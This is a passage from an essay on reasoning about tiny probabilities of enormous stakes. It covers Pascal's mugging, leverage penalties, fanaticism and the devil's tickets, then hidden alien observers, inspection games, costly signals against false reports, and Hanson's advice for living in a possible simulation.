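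Bradley Monton, another philosopher, replies that someone whose coin lands tails is back where she started and should toss again, so she will eventually wager for God. This doesn't work for every method. If she rolls a die with 4 sides, then one with 9, then 16 and so on, wagering only on a 1, she has just a 50 percent chance of ever doing so. A simpler reply is that a certainty of heaven is plainly better than a small chance of it, so something must be wrong with arithmetic that ranks them equally. That seems right, but anyone who fixes the arithmetic by ranking infinite prizes according to their probability has to say which observer is most likely to give them.

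### Pascal's mugging

The argument does not depend on infinite stakes. In *Pascal’s mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger promises to return the next day with ten times what is in it. Pascal puts the chance of this at about 1 in 1,000 and refuses. The mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal thinks the mugger is much less likely to keep that promise and refuses again.

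The mugger then claims to have magic powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. At Pascal's odds, that promise is worth 100 happy days on average, a net gain of about 99, so he hands over the wallet.

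If Pascal makes a mistake, it is assigning the same probability to every possible promise. He was right to lower the probability when the offer rose from 100 livres to 20,000. Once he commits to one figure for any promise, the mugger only has to name a big enough number.

However, lowering the probability each time may not be enough. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines someone demanding five dollars and threatening to kill 3^^^^3 people in a simulation if he doesn't get it. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it. 3^^^^3 is far larger again. A standard way of setting priors gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Since 3^^^^3 can be described in a few symbols, the prior falls only slightly while the number of people threatened becomes too large to picture.

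A person would laugh at the mugger, but Yudkowsky worried about an artificial intelligence that followed the arithmetic exactly. He had no solution, but said he would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger.

One of his readers asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely, since the mugger might kill the people anyway. Another replied that people do what they say more often than chance would predict. Even a very weak tendency is enough to favor paying when this many lives are at stake.

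### Objecting to the probability

Robin Hanson proposed a way to make the probability fall fast enough, which Yudkowsky called a *leverage penalty*. If one person's choice decides the fate of N people, only about one person in N can be in that position, so most people who think they are must be mistaken. The probability that you can save N people should therefore be about k/N, where k is some constant, and the expected number you save is k, however large N gets. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik, 2016) describes this as the most popular answer in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post.

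Suppose k is one in a billion. Then a threat to a thousand people puts an expected billionth of a life at stake, and so does a threat to 3^^^^3 people. If you would pay $10 million to save a life, avoiding either threat is worth one cent, so it isn't worth paying five dollars.

Yudkowsky objected that with a large enough N, no evidence could persuade you. He imagined a mugger who opens a fiery portal in the sky to prove his powers. If there is a 1 in a trillion chance that you are dreaming or that someone is tricking you, seeing the portal can multiply the odds that the mugger is telling the truth by at most a trillion. That is far too little to overcome the penalty for a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10^100 zeros).

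Tomasik thinks this result may be correct, because in a universe with that much computing power, far more people would see fake portals than real ones. For smaller numbers, evidence can outweigh the penalty. For example, a president with nuclear weapons can affect billions of people, but she has plenty of evidence that she is the president.

Hanson's penalty lowers the probability that you can influence the observer, but it does little to reduce the probability that a dangerous observer exists. A person can consistently think there is a 1 in 100 chance that aliens are here and a less than 1 in a billion chance that they will spare humanity because of her prayers.

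### Objecting to the decision rule

Even if the probability stands, a person can refuse the mugger if her utility has an upper limit. Bostrom's Pascal thinks that doubling the number of happy days always doubles their value. If no future could be worth more to him than a quadrillion happy days, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of anything would be worth at most a tenth of a happy day, so he should keep his wallet.

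An upper limit on value leads to strange choices in other cases. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes two bets on a fair coin for someone who values ten billion years of happy life at close to the limit. The first bet gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The limit implies that the person should take the first bet, giving up the chance of a vastly longer happy life to avoid the risk of one more second of misery.

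Keeping improbable threats from dominating a decision requires a limit on how bad things can get, which is harder to accept than a limit on how good they can get. Another year of suffering seems just as bad as the one before it. If deaths beyond ten billion hardly mattered, a person should choose a 99 percent chance of a trillion deaths and a 1 percent chance of none over the certainty of ten billion.

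Another option is to ignore small probabilities altogether. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and Monton, who defends the idea, calls it *Nicolausian discounting* after him. According to a *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugger.

Monton argues that expected value is a good guide when you can make the same bet many times, but that we live only once. If Pascal met a mugger like Bostrom's every day, it would take about 19 trillion years before he had an even chance of meeting one who kept his word.

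Wilkinson (2022, *In defense of fanaticism*) replies that this argument is less convincing for moral choices, because many people make them and some of the long shots can succeed across the whole group. That reply works for independent risks. If eight billion people each ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death, about 8,000 will die. But a dangerous observer over Earth is a single risk that we all share, so having more people doesn't average it out.

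Ignoring small probabilities also makes your decision depend on how you describe the danger. Suppose you ignore any outcome with a probability below 1 in a million, and the chance of an alien attack this century is 1 in 100,000. You would take the attack seriously. But if you list an attack in each year as a separate outcome, each has a probability of about 1 in 10 million, and you would ignore all of them.

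Beckstead and Thomas offer a revised version that avoids this. It sets aside the most extreme outcomes at each end, up to a fixed total probability, and uses them only to break ties. In the example, the combined probability of the yearly attacks exceeds this threshold, so they count. But the threshold is still sharp, so a chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. A mugger can also succeed again if he gets his victim's credence slightly above the threshold.

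Nick Smith also defends treating very small probabilities as zero. He argues that nobody can measure probabilities exactly, so a reasonable rule has to allow it. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would then apply to the new cut-off. If we may ignore anything below one in a million, we may ignore anything below two in a million, and so on until we may ignore everything.

### Wilkinson's defence of long shots

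Wilkinson thinks all these escapes create worse problems than they solve. He imagines someone with $2,000 to give away, who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Most people find this absurd, and Wilkinson shares the intuition, but he argues that we should accept it.

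He doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk.

His main argument uses only a weak principle called *stochastic dominance*, which says that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. Suppose you would rather save one life for certain than take a one in a million chance of saving a vast number. The total value of the world also depends on things that you are unsure about and that neither choice affects, such as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley.

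Suppose this uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very fat tails, and has a spread of a million lives. Saving one life for certain raises your chance of reaching any given level of total value by at most about 3 in 10 million. The long shot raises your chance of reaching the level at the middle of the curve by 5 in 10 million. If its prize is large enough, the long shot also does better at every other level, so it stochastically dominates saving the one life.

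But if you studied the Indus Valley until you knew exactly how well people had lived there, you would prefer to save the one life, whatever you had found. So you would have to choose the long shot today while knowing that any discovery would change your mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than accepting long shots.

The argument depends on our uncertainty about the past having fat tails. Someone whose uncertainty is narrower can still prefer the one life without contradiction. Wilkinson replies that we are also unsure how many inhabited planets the universe has. He cites work by Christian Tarsney suggesting that this uncertainty has the shape the argument needs for long shots with a probability of at least one in a billion.

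Even if this argument is right, it is about doing good for the world. Wilkinson concedes that in choices about your own life, it seems reasonable to care how that one life actually turns out.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas show that no way of weighing tiny probabilities against enormous stakes fits all our intuitions. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, which sounds like a good deal. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1 percent with each swap. After about 13,800 swaps, your chance of any extra life is one in a million. After 50,000, your ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than 1 chance in 10^21 of working, so you almost certainly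 die that night.

There are only three ways to respond:

- *Timidity* means refusing one of the swaps, although it offers vastly more for a tiny extra risk.
- *Recklessness* means accepting that the last ticket is better than the first.
- *Non-transitivity* means holding that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

The same problem arises with threats, if the devil's deals involve years of suffering. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) describes the reckless view of disasters as the claim that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

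Upper limits and thresholds are forms of timidity, while Wilkinson's view is a form of recklessness, which has its own paradoxes. One involves a gamble with a 1 in 2 chance of paying 2 units of utility, a 1 in 4 chance of paying 4, a 1 in 8 chance of paying 8, and so on for ever. Its expected utility is infinite, although every possible payment is finite. Someone who accepts this view would therefore gladly swap whatever their ticket paid for a fresh ticket, even though the two tickets were equally good before the first was played.

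Recklessness also leads to Pascal's wager. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than any sure thing, the same chance of living forever must be better than that sure thing too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but instead spend nearly everything on looking for a way to achieve infinite value. They keep looking even as they grow more certain that there isn't one, because they never become completely certain.

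A person who chooses a timid theory may still find that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes determine what she should do. If she gives some credence to a reckless theory and uses expected utility to deal with her uncertainty about which theory is right, the enormous values in the reckless theory dominate the calculation. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as a possible reason not to handle moral uncertainty that way.

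### A dangerous observer at one in a million

One in a million is not an especially small probability by these standards. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely take precautions or buy insurance against risks of that size. But the chance that something you do would avert a danger may be far smaller than the chance that the danger exists.

If a person with about 40 years left to live thinks there is a one in a million chance that a hidden observer will kill her, her expected loss is a millionth of 40 years, or about 21 minutes. That is the most time she should spend on a defence that would protect her completely. A defence that worked one time in a hundred would be worth about 13 seconds. Bounded utility and Hanson's penalty hardly change this, because her own life is a stake of ordinary size. If she ignores all probabilities below 1 in 100,000, she should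 do nothing.

For everyone alive today, the same credence means 8,000 expected deaths. A project that reduced the danger by a tenth would save 800 lives on average. Wilkinson cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that malaria nets prevent a child's death for about $3,710. At that price, nets could save 800 lives for about $3 million. If the project costs more than that, the money would do more good spent on nets.

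The positions differ on the far future. Tomasik quotes an estimate that it could hold 10^52 people. Suppose the worrier finds something that might reduce the danger by one part in a trillion trillion, giving her a 1 in 10^30 chance of saving them all.

| Position | What the act is worth |
|---|---|
| Expected value with no upper limit | 10^22 lives |
| Hanson's leverage penalty | Less than one life, because 1 in 10^30 is far too high |
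| Utility with a limit at a trillion lives | A billionth of a billionth of a life |
| Ignoring probabilities below one in a billion | Nothing |

Only someone who accepts the top row has to take the act seriously, and even she has little reason to spend time on observers. Anything that could end humanity puts the same 10^52 lives at stake, so that number cancels out when she compares dangers. If a pandemic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity, halving that risk does a hundred times as much good as halving the risk from the observer. People also know much more about stopping viruses than about reducing the danger from a hidden observer.

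## When the observer or the informant acts strategically

Unlike a virus, a hidden observer may well care whether anyone has noticed it, and it chooses how much to show us. The people who report hidden observers also choose what to tell us, and some of them gain when others believe them. How we respond to weak evidence can therefore change how much of it there is and how far we can trust it.

### Why an observer would hide

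Vinding thinks the most likely reason for aliens to visit is to study how life on Earth evolves. If civilisations are rare, aliens could learn a lot from each one about others they may meet later. Researchers who study animals or people try not to disturb them, because disturbance changes the behaviour they want to study. Vinding estimates a 75 percent chance that aliens with this motive would avoid being clearly visible, though they might occasionally show themselves to test our reaction.

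A researcher of this kind is interested in what we do but doesn't need us to do anything in particular. Someone who changed her conduct to please it would only give it worse data. Vinding suggests one exception, which is that the aliens might step in to prevent a nuclear war because they would probably learn more from a civilisation that survives than from one that destroys itself. That possibility could matter to a general's decisions, but it doesn't help anyone choose a career.

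Hanson tries to explain why aliens who are here to stop us expanding through the galaxy would let people glimpse them but never talk to us. He claims only that his story isn't crazy. In it, the aliens want us to accept that limit on expansion willingly. Social animals tend to imitate those who rank above them, so the aliens show us brief, impressive feats and wait for us to treat them as the top of our hierarchy. They stay silent because we would ask about their customs and plans, and many of us would hate some of the answers.

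If he is right, our conduct matters to the aliens only at the scale of a civilisation. They would care whether humans colonise the galaxy, which nobody alive today is likely to decide. So an ordinary person could believe his account and still have no reason to act differently.

*The Extraterrestrial Hypothesis*, a philosophy paper that argues against treating the subject as taboo, suggests a more threatening motive for hiding. It assumes that aliens want to survive and gather information, since both are useful for almost any goal. They would watch us for as long as we were interesting and destroy us only if we became dangerous. They would hide because we might interfere with their probes, demand something in return for what they learn, or prepare a defence. When they couldn't hide, for instance while testing our defences or collecting biological samples, they would try to mislead us about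 what we saw.

This dual-goals hypothesis fits our survival better than the novelist Liu Cixin's *dark forest* hypothesis, in which every civilisation destroys any other it finds. An ancient civilisation with that policy could have sent probes to wipe out life on Earth long before humans existed.

On the dual-goals hypothesis, our conduct could matter a great deal, but behaving well wouldn't help, because the aliens would judge us by what we could do to them. According to the paper, superintelligent AI is perhaps the technology that would worry them most. Looking for the aliens could also be risky, because we would be harder to destroy if we knew about them. If the aliens were Vinding's researchers instead, our discovering them would mostly spoil their study.

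These motives all predict roughly what people already report, but that is weaker support than it seems, because the people who proposed the motives knew about the reports. With enough possible motives to choose from, someone can always find one that fits.

Suppose aliens who are here could have any of 50 equally likely motives. One gives a 90 percent chance of occasional glimpses, and the other 49 each give a 1 percent chance. The probability of occasional glimpses if aliens are here is then 0.02 × 90 percent plus 0.98 × 1 percent, or about 2.8 percent. Thinking of the motive that fits has raised the figure only from 1 percent to 2.8 percent. It would raise the figure much more only if the motive were already plausible before anyone looked at the sightings.

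Vinding's motive does best by this standard, because humans already study other species this way and the information would be useful for many different goals. Hanson's does worse because it depends on the glimpses impressing us, and after decades of sightings the Pentagon's investigators still have found no sign of anyone we could imitate. The dual-goals hypothesis starts from a plausible assumption about self-interest, but it allows for deception, and an observer that may be deceiving us is compatible with almost any sighting. A passage on Overcoming Bias goes further, suggesting that "what we see is what they want us to see". That would be equally true of a clear sky and a landing on the White House lawn, so neither could count as evidence for it.

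### The inspection game

People who fear or accommodate the observer often assume that it enforces rules. Game theorists have a simple model of enforcement, the *inspection game*, in which one side decides whether to check and the other decides whether to break a rule.

Let g be what a violator gains by breaking the rule and F the penalty if the inspector catches him, which happens only if she checks. She loses k whenever she checks and gains B if she catches a violation. Each cell of the table gives the violator's payoff, then the inspector's net gain or loss from checking.

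| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | g − F, B − k | g, 0 |
| Obey the rule | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

If F is greater than g and B is greater than k, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, nobody breaks the rule and her checks waste money. If she then stops checking, people gain by breaking the rule, which gives her a reason to start again.

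The stable outcome, called a Nash equilibrium, is for both sides to be unpredictable. Let q be the probability of a check. Breaking the rule gains g − qF on average, so the violator is indifferent when:

q = g/F

Let v be the probability of a violation. Checking gains vB − k on average, so the inspector is indifferent when:

v = k/B

At these probabilities, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

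Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, solves this game for ticket checks on public transport. As an invented example, suppose the fare is $3, the fine is $60 and checking a passenger costs $1.50. The transport company keeps the fines, so B is also $60. Inspectors should then check 5 percent of passengers (3/60), and 2.5 percent of passengers (1.5/60) will travel without a ticket.

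Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If the fare doubled, fare dodging would stay at 2.5 percent, but inspectors would check twice as often. A higher fine reduces dodging only if it makes catching people more valuable to the inspector. If the state doubled the fine and kept the extra $60, the company would check half as often and just as many people would dodge. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) ran an inspection game as an experiment and found that fines deterred people from breaking the rules. The model predicts this when the inspector keeps the fine.

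In equilibrium, the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. Munich's treasurer complained in 1997 that the city's ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before any checks began. Inspectors who are easy to recognise mainly catch people who aren't watching for them.

When the observer is hidden, the person deciding whether to obey is also unsure whether it exists. If p is the credence that it exists and q is the chance that it checks if it exists, obeying is worthwhile when pqF is greater than g, where F is the penalty and g is the gain from disobeying. A passenger who knows that inspectors check 5 percent of tickets faces the same average fine as one who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a hidden camera checks everyone. Even if the observer watches constantly, obeying is worthwhile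 only when p is greater than g/F. At a credence of 1 percent, the penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain from disobeying.

However, the two passengers will learn different things from experience. One free ride without a fine proves that there is no infallible camera that fines people on the spot, but it is only weak evidence against inspectors who check 5 percent of rides. Every day, people do almost everything an alien might forbid, and no penalty follows. This nearly rules out an observer that watches everyone and punishes promptly, but not one that is saving the penalties for later.

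### Whether to tell people that you are watching

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a building to make people feel watched at little expense. He described it in letters he wrote from Russia in 1787 and published as *Panopticon*, and he credited his brother with the idea. The cells form a ring around a central lodge, from which an inspector can see into all of them. Blinds and partitions stop the prisoners from seeing whether he is there. A tin tube from each cell to the lodge lets the inspector talk to one prisoner without the others knowing that he is busy.

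Bentham thought the ideal would be to watch every prisoner at every moment. Since that was impossible, he wanted each prisoner to have reason to believe that someone was watching and no way to confirm that nobody was. In a later proposal, which *The Panopticon* excerpts, he calls the effect "the sentiment of a sort of omnipresence".

In the inspection game, the panopticon works partly by making checks easy, because one inspector can look into any cell without getting up. But a prisoner who works out the odds of being seen may be deterred less than Bentham hoped. In a ring of 48 cells, an inspector who looks into one cell at a time sees each prisoner about 2 percent of the time. That deters an offence that takes a moment only if the penalty is more than 48 times the gain. An escape that takes hours of sawing is much easier to deter, because the inspector will probably look in before the prisoner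 finishes.

Prisoners in Bentham's panopticon can always see the inspector's lodge, and they know the rules and who will punish them for breaking them. The design hides only whether the inspector is looking at any given moment. An alien probe that hides its existence, its rules and its penalties gives most people no reason to behave differently.

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear studied when it is better to announce where checks will fall. He starts with speeding drivers. Suppose a 100-mile road has enough police to watch 10 miles of it. A driver gains $5 for each mile of speeding and pays a fine for each mile on which the police catch her.

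| Fine per mile | Miles without speeding if the police hide | Miles without speeding if the police announce where they are |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | 10 |
| $30 | 0 | 10 |

When the police hide, a speeding driver has a 10 percent chance of a fine on every mile. If the fine is $100, she expects to lose $10 for each mile she speeds, so she slows down everywhere. If it is $30, she expects to lose only $3 and speeds everywhere, so the police do better to announce where they are and at least prevent speeding on the 10 miles they patrol. Secrecy deters speeding when the chance of a check is greater than the driver's gain from speeding divided by the fine. When the chance is lower, it is better to concentrate the checks and tell people where they are. Lazear applies this to school tests and recommends telling students exactly what the test will cover when learning is hard for them.

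Police can also concentrate their checks in certain periods. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that short, random periods of intense policing can be part of the best way to minimise crime. Suppose it takes a 20 percent chance of a check to deter drivers from speeding, and police can check only 10 percent of drivers on average. Spreading the checks evenly would deter nobody. If police instead check slightly more than 20 percent of drivers on just under half the days, and tell people which days, they deter speeding on those days.

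An inspector who can commit to a rate of checking also does better to announce it. In the ticket example, the company could promise to check slightly more than 5 percent of passengers, and do so. Everyone who does the sums would then buy a ticket, and the company would take in almost exactly as much as before, about $2.93 per passenger after the cost of checks. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this inspector leadership. It depends on people believing the announcement, because once everyone is paying, the company would save money by stopping the checks.

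An observer has little power to deter people who doubt it exists. If you think there is a 1 percent chance that it is here, its constant watching affects you no more than a police patrol that covers 1 mile in 100. It could deter you far better by landing and announcing its rules. Its silence is therefore evidence that it isn't trying to deter us, and favours motives like those Vinding describes, in which it doesn't mind how we behave.

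An observer might stay hidden to see how we behave when we think we are alone, and then reward or punish us for it. Shops do this to their staff with mystery shoppers, who pose as customers. The staff know what good service is, but if an observer also hides its standards, we can't tell whether changing our behavior would please or annoy it.

### When false claims become profitable

Most people will never deal with an observer directly, only with someone who says there is one and whose incentives depend on how others react. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study decisions based on data that people can manipulate. The more a decision depends on the data, the more people manipulate it, and the less informative it becomes.

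In a hypothetical city of 1,000 apartment buildings, 10 have a landlord who hides cameras. Each of those 10 has a 50 percent chance of a complaint from a tenant who notices, and each of the other 990 has a 1 percent chance of a mistaken complaint. A complaint therefore has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises the probability that a building has a hidden camera from 1 percent to about 34 percent.

Now the city starts paying $1,000 to any tenant who complains, to cover a hotel during the search. Some tenants who have noticed nothing complain anyway. The table shows what happens as the chance of such a lie in each building rises.

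| Chance that a tenant who noticed nothing lies | Likelihood ratio of a complaint | Probability of a camera after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 34% |
| 1% | 25 | 20% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5% |

The honest tenants are as reliable as they were before the payments, but the city can't tell them from the liars, so their complaints also lose most of their value as evidence. The same happens to an honest pilot's report of a strange craft if hoaxes become profitable.

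Lying may limit itself. If the city pays only while complaints have at least a 5 percent chance of being true, lying will increase until that chance falls to 5 percent, which happens when about 9.6 percent of tenants with nothing to report are lying. If more tenants lied, the city would stop paying and the liars would lose interest. The complaints would still be far less informative than they were.

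An informant's reward can be attention. One piece of advice on Marginal Revolution is to write about aliens now and gain status when the truth comes out. That reward comes only if the aliens are real, so it gives no advantage to someone who knows his story is false. But he can get interviews and book sales immediately, whether or not the story is true.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing to send it and nobody can check it. The listener can still learn from it when both want the same thing, as when one driver tells another that the road ahead is icy. The listener learns very little when the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the message is true.

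A *costly signal* is one whose cost deters people with a false claim from sending it. If R is the reward for convincing others, the signal separates true claims from false ones when sending it costs less than R for people whose claim is true and more than R for people whose claim is false.

The city could create such a signal by asking each tenant who complains for a $1,200 deposit, which it returns if the search finds a camera. Suppose a search finds 90 percent of cameras and never mistakes anything else for one. A liar knows only that 1 percent of buildings have cameras, so he expects to lose almost all of the deposit. Even with the $1,000 payment, complaining costs him about $190 on average. An honest tenant who has noticed something suspicious has a 34 percent chance of being right, so she gains about $160 on average and still complains. But if the deposit were more than about $1,430,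 she would stay silent too, so requiring a signal that costs too much also deters honest people who are unsure.

Taking a risk to make a claim is a useful signal only if the risk is greater for people whose claims are false. The ridicule that pilots risk by reporting a spacecraft fails this test, because it is about the same whether they saw a spacecraft or a satellite. Sworn testimony about a named building that inspectors can visit is a better signal, because only a false statement could lead to a perjury charge.

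Burchett's warning is close to cheap talk. He hasn't described the material that alarmed him, so nobody can show that he is wrong. He may be completely sincere, but he would have risked little more by giving the warning insincerely. He could put more at risk by naming a document and a date by which the Pentagon would have to release it, because he would look foolish if the document turned out to be dull.

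The deposit also works only if a search can settle the question. No search could rule out alien probes, so nobody could fairly decide when a claimant should lose the money. For claims like these, the remaining option is to decide in advance what evidence would justify a reaction.

### Refusing to react below a standard

Suppose the city loses $2,000 if it reacts to a complaint when there is no camera and gains $20,000 if it reacts when there is one. It breaks even when the probability of a camera is 2/22, or 9.1 percent. An honest complaint has a 34 percent chance of being right, so the city should react to it. But if 10 percent of tenants with nothing to report start lying because the city reacts, the results for 1,000 buildings are very different. The last row assumes that tenants could photograph two of the cameras and that one liar fakes a picture.

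| Policy | True complaints acted on | False complaints acted on | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| React to all complaints, if nobody lies | 5 | 10 | $80,000 |
| React to all complaints, with lying at 10% | 5.5 | 108 | −$106,000 |
| Never react | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| React only to complaints with a photograph | 2 | 1 | $38,000 |

The top row shows the best result, but the city can't achieve it, because reacting to every complaint attracts liars. Of the policies the city can choose, requiring a photograph does best, even though the city then ignores three real cameras.

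The policy is hard to keep. Once the requirement has deterred the liars, a complaint without a photograph has about a 23 percent chance of being true. That is well above the break-even probability, so an official looking at a single complaint would want to make an exception. If tenants learn that officials make exceptions, the lying starts again. This is why Frankel and Kartik say the decision-maker has to *commit* to using the data less than seems right at the time.

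Decision-makers can give data less weight without ignoring it. The city could answer complaints that come without photographs by sending a leaflet on how to find a hidden camera, since a leaflet gives people no reason to lie. Similarly, a government can log reports of strange craft and check them against satellite positions, which takes little effort and doesn't reward anyone for inventing a sighting.

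The argument also applies to Bostrom's mugger. He has a reason to make wild promises only if some of his victims hand over their wallets.

But this argument applies mainly to governments, newspapers and large groups of voters. One reader who loses sleep over Burchett's warning does almost nothing to encourage the next one. She still has reason to be sceptical, because millions of other people's reactions have already made such warnings rewarding, which lowers the likelihood ratio of the one she has just heard.

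### If the observer is real and punishes

Anyone who acts only when the evidence meets a set standard will ignore an observer that hides well until it is too late, because that observer will never leave enough evidence.

Ignoring evidence below the standard has an expected loss of pL, where p is the chance that a punishing observer exists but the evidence for it falls below the standard, and L is the harm that reacting would have prevented. The benefit is M, the amount that people would otherwise lose by reacting to false claims, so the standard is worth keeping when M is greater than pL. If false alarms would take 3 days of a person's life in total and p is 1 in 10,000, she should drop the standard only if the punishment is worse than losing 30,000 days, or 82 years, which is longer than most adults have left to live. For humanity as a whole, L could be much larger, and the choice then depends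 on how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

An observer that punishes people to change their behaviour also has a reason to meet the standard. If we publish what evidence we need, a civilisation that can cross interstellar space can easily provide it. And if it knows that we never respond to rumours, it gains nothing by punishing us for ignoring them. The standard fails against an observer that deliberately keeps its evidence weak and punishes people for ignoring it, perhaps out of cruelty or because it values obedience without proof. We can't rule out such an observer, but we have no more reason to expect it than one that punishes gullible people.

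Secret police are a much more realistic danger. In a dictatorship, informers hide, and people go to prison for what they say in private. Someone who waited for proof that a neighbour was an informer would get it only when she was arrested. If telling a joke about the president is worth $1 to her and a prison sentence is as bad as losing $100,000, she should keep quiet whenever the chance that someone will report her is above 1 in 100,000. She has good reason to be afraid because she knows the rule, the penalty and roughly how common informers are.

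A government that uses informers gains from exaggerated reports of them. If it can afford informers in only one café in twenty, a rumour that they are in every café makes people act as if there were twenty times as many, at no extra expense. Tax offices use a milder version of this tactic when they send letters threatening audits. Someone who passes on a warning about surveillance may therefore help the watchers while trying to help the people being watched.

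### When there is nothing to hide

In the inspection game, the chance of a check matters only because g, the gain from breaking the rule, is positive. A person who gains nothing by breaking the rule obeys it however likely they think it is that someone is watching. If you already behave in a way you wouldn't mind an observer seeing, you can decide how to behave without knowing whether there is one.

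Following this advice does little harm when the hidden conduct was a bad idea anyway, since people have good reasons to pay their taxes and treat their staff decently whether or not aliens are watching. The harm is greater when the conduct is harmless but private. A man who gives up singing in the shower because a probe might be listening loses a real pleasure, however likely or unlikely he thinks that is.

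The advice also assumes that the observer shares your standards. A dissident may be proud of everything she says and still go to prison for it. An alien that objected to eating meat or building rockets would still object if we did so with a clear conscience. On the dual-goals hypothesis, even a peaceful civilisation could become dangerous enough for the observer to destroy.

Being watched can also be bad in itself. The guest in the rented room wants to find the camera even if she does nothing embarrassing there, because she hasn't agreed to be filmed.

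Finally, inspectors make mistakes. Avenhaus includes false alarms in his model of arms control, where an innocent country suffers a loss whenever the inspector wrongly accuses it. A train passenger who has paid for a monthly pass but left it at home has done nothing dishonest, but she still has reason to wonder whether an inspector will get on.

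## A test case in which the observer runs the world

If our world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it could switch off the universe, which is more than a ticket inspector or the secret police could do. The case for accommodating a hidden observer should seem strongest here, because nobody could fight this one and keeping it happy might keep us alive.

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argues that at least one of three claims is true. Civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can simulate their own past in detail, or those that survive almost never do it, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. Suppose only 1 civilisation in 100 runs these simulations, but each of those runs 10,000 of a history like ours. That makes an average of 100 simulated histories for every real one. If the people in them have experiences like ours, about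 99 percent of all people with such experiences live in simulations, and you can't tell from anything you see that you belong to the other 1 percent.

This argument assumes that a computer can produce a conscious mind, and that people who can't tell which group they are in should judge their odds by the size of the groups. Bostrom suggested giving the three claims roughly equal weight, which makes the chance that we are in a simulation about 1 in 3. In *1% Skepticism* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers the main objections, including John Searle's view that digital computers can never be conscious. He finds none strong enough to justify a credence of zero, and suggests that 0.1 to 1 percent is not plainly too high.

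Others are more doubtful. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, argues that simulations start out less probable than ordinary worlds, and that his evidence is more likely in an ordinary world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On whether we’re living in a simulation* (2024), argues that our descendants' computers would have to fit inside our universe, so any universe they simulated would presumably be smaller than ours. By the same reasoning, anyone simulating us lives in a larger universe and isn't our descendant. He grants that there are ways around this, such as showing distant galaxies only in low detail, but finds them confusing. If he is right, we know less about what the simulators want, since most guesses start from what our descendants might want.

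### Hanson's advice

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) says that you should base decisions on a weighted average over the worlds you might be living in. If an act would have different consequences in a simulation, and you care about them, then any credence above zero that you are in one should influence your choice somewhat. The right adjustment can be too small to notice, though, as with a 1 percent credence in aliens.

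Hanson works out which way to adjust by imagining that someone in the future has simulated a party at the turn of the millennium in order to attend it. The simulation might last one night and contain only the people in the building. If the visitor wandered off into the city, the computer might erase the guests and create people on the street instead. A guest who knew this would have little reason to save for retirement, and if she wanted to live, she would make sure that everyone had a good time and nobody left.

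Nobody knows that they are at that party. Hanson argues that we can still draw conclusions if the simulations we might be in mostly push our decisions in the same direction. He guesses at the simulators' motives from why people make simulations now, which is for research and, perhaps far more often, for entertainment. Each piece of advice depends on an assumption about the simulators. The last column, which is not Hanson's, gives an assumption that would remove the reason for the advice or reverse the advice.

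| Advice | What it assumes about the simulators | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Live more for today | They rarely run a simulation through all of history | They usually let simulations run on |
| Care less about distant people | They save computing power by faking people far from the action | They simulate everyone fully |
| Make the world look likely to become rich | They prefer worlds that resemble their own past | They study civilisations that fail |
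| Join pivotal events and keep them going | They care most about turning points and may stop after one | They study everyday life |
| Be entertaining | They watch for fun | They do research and need natural behaviour |
| Keep famous people happy and interested in you | They play famous people and quit when bored | They never take part |
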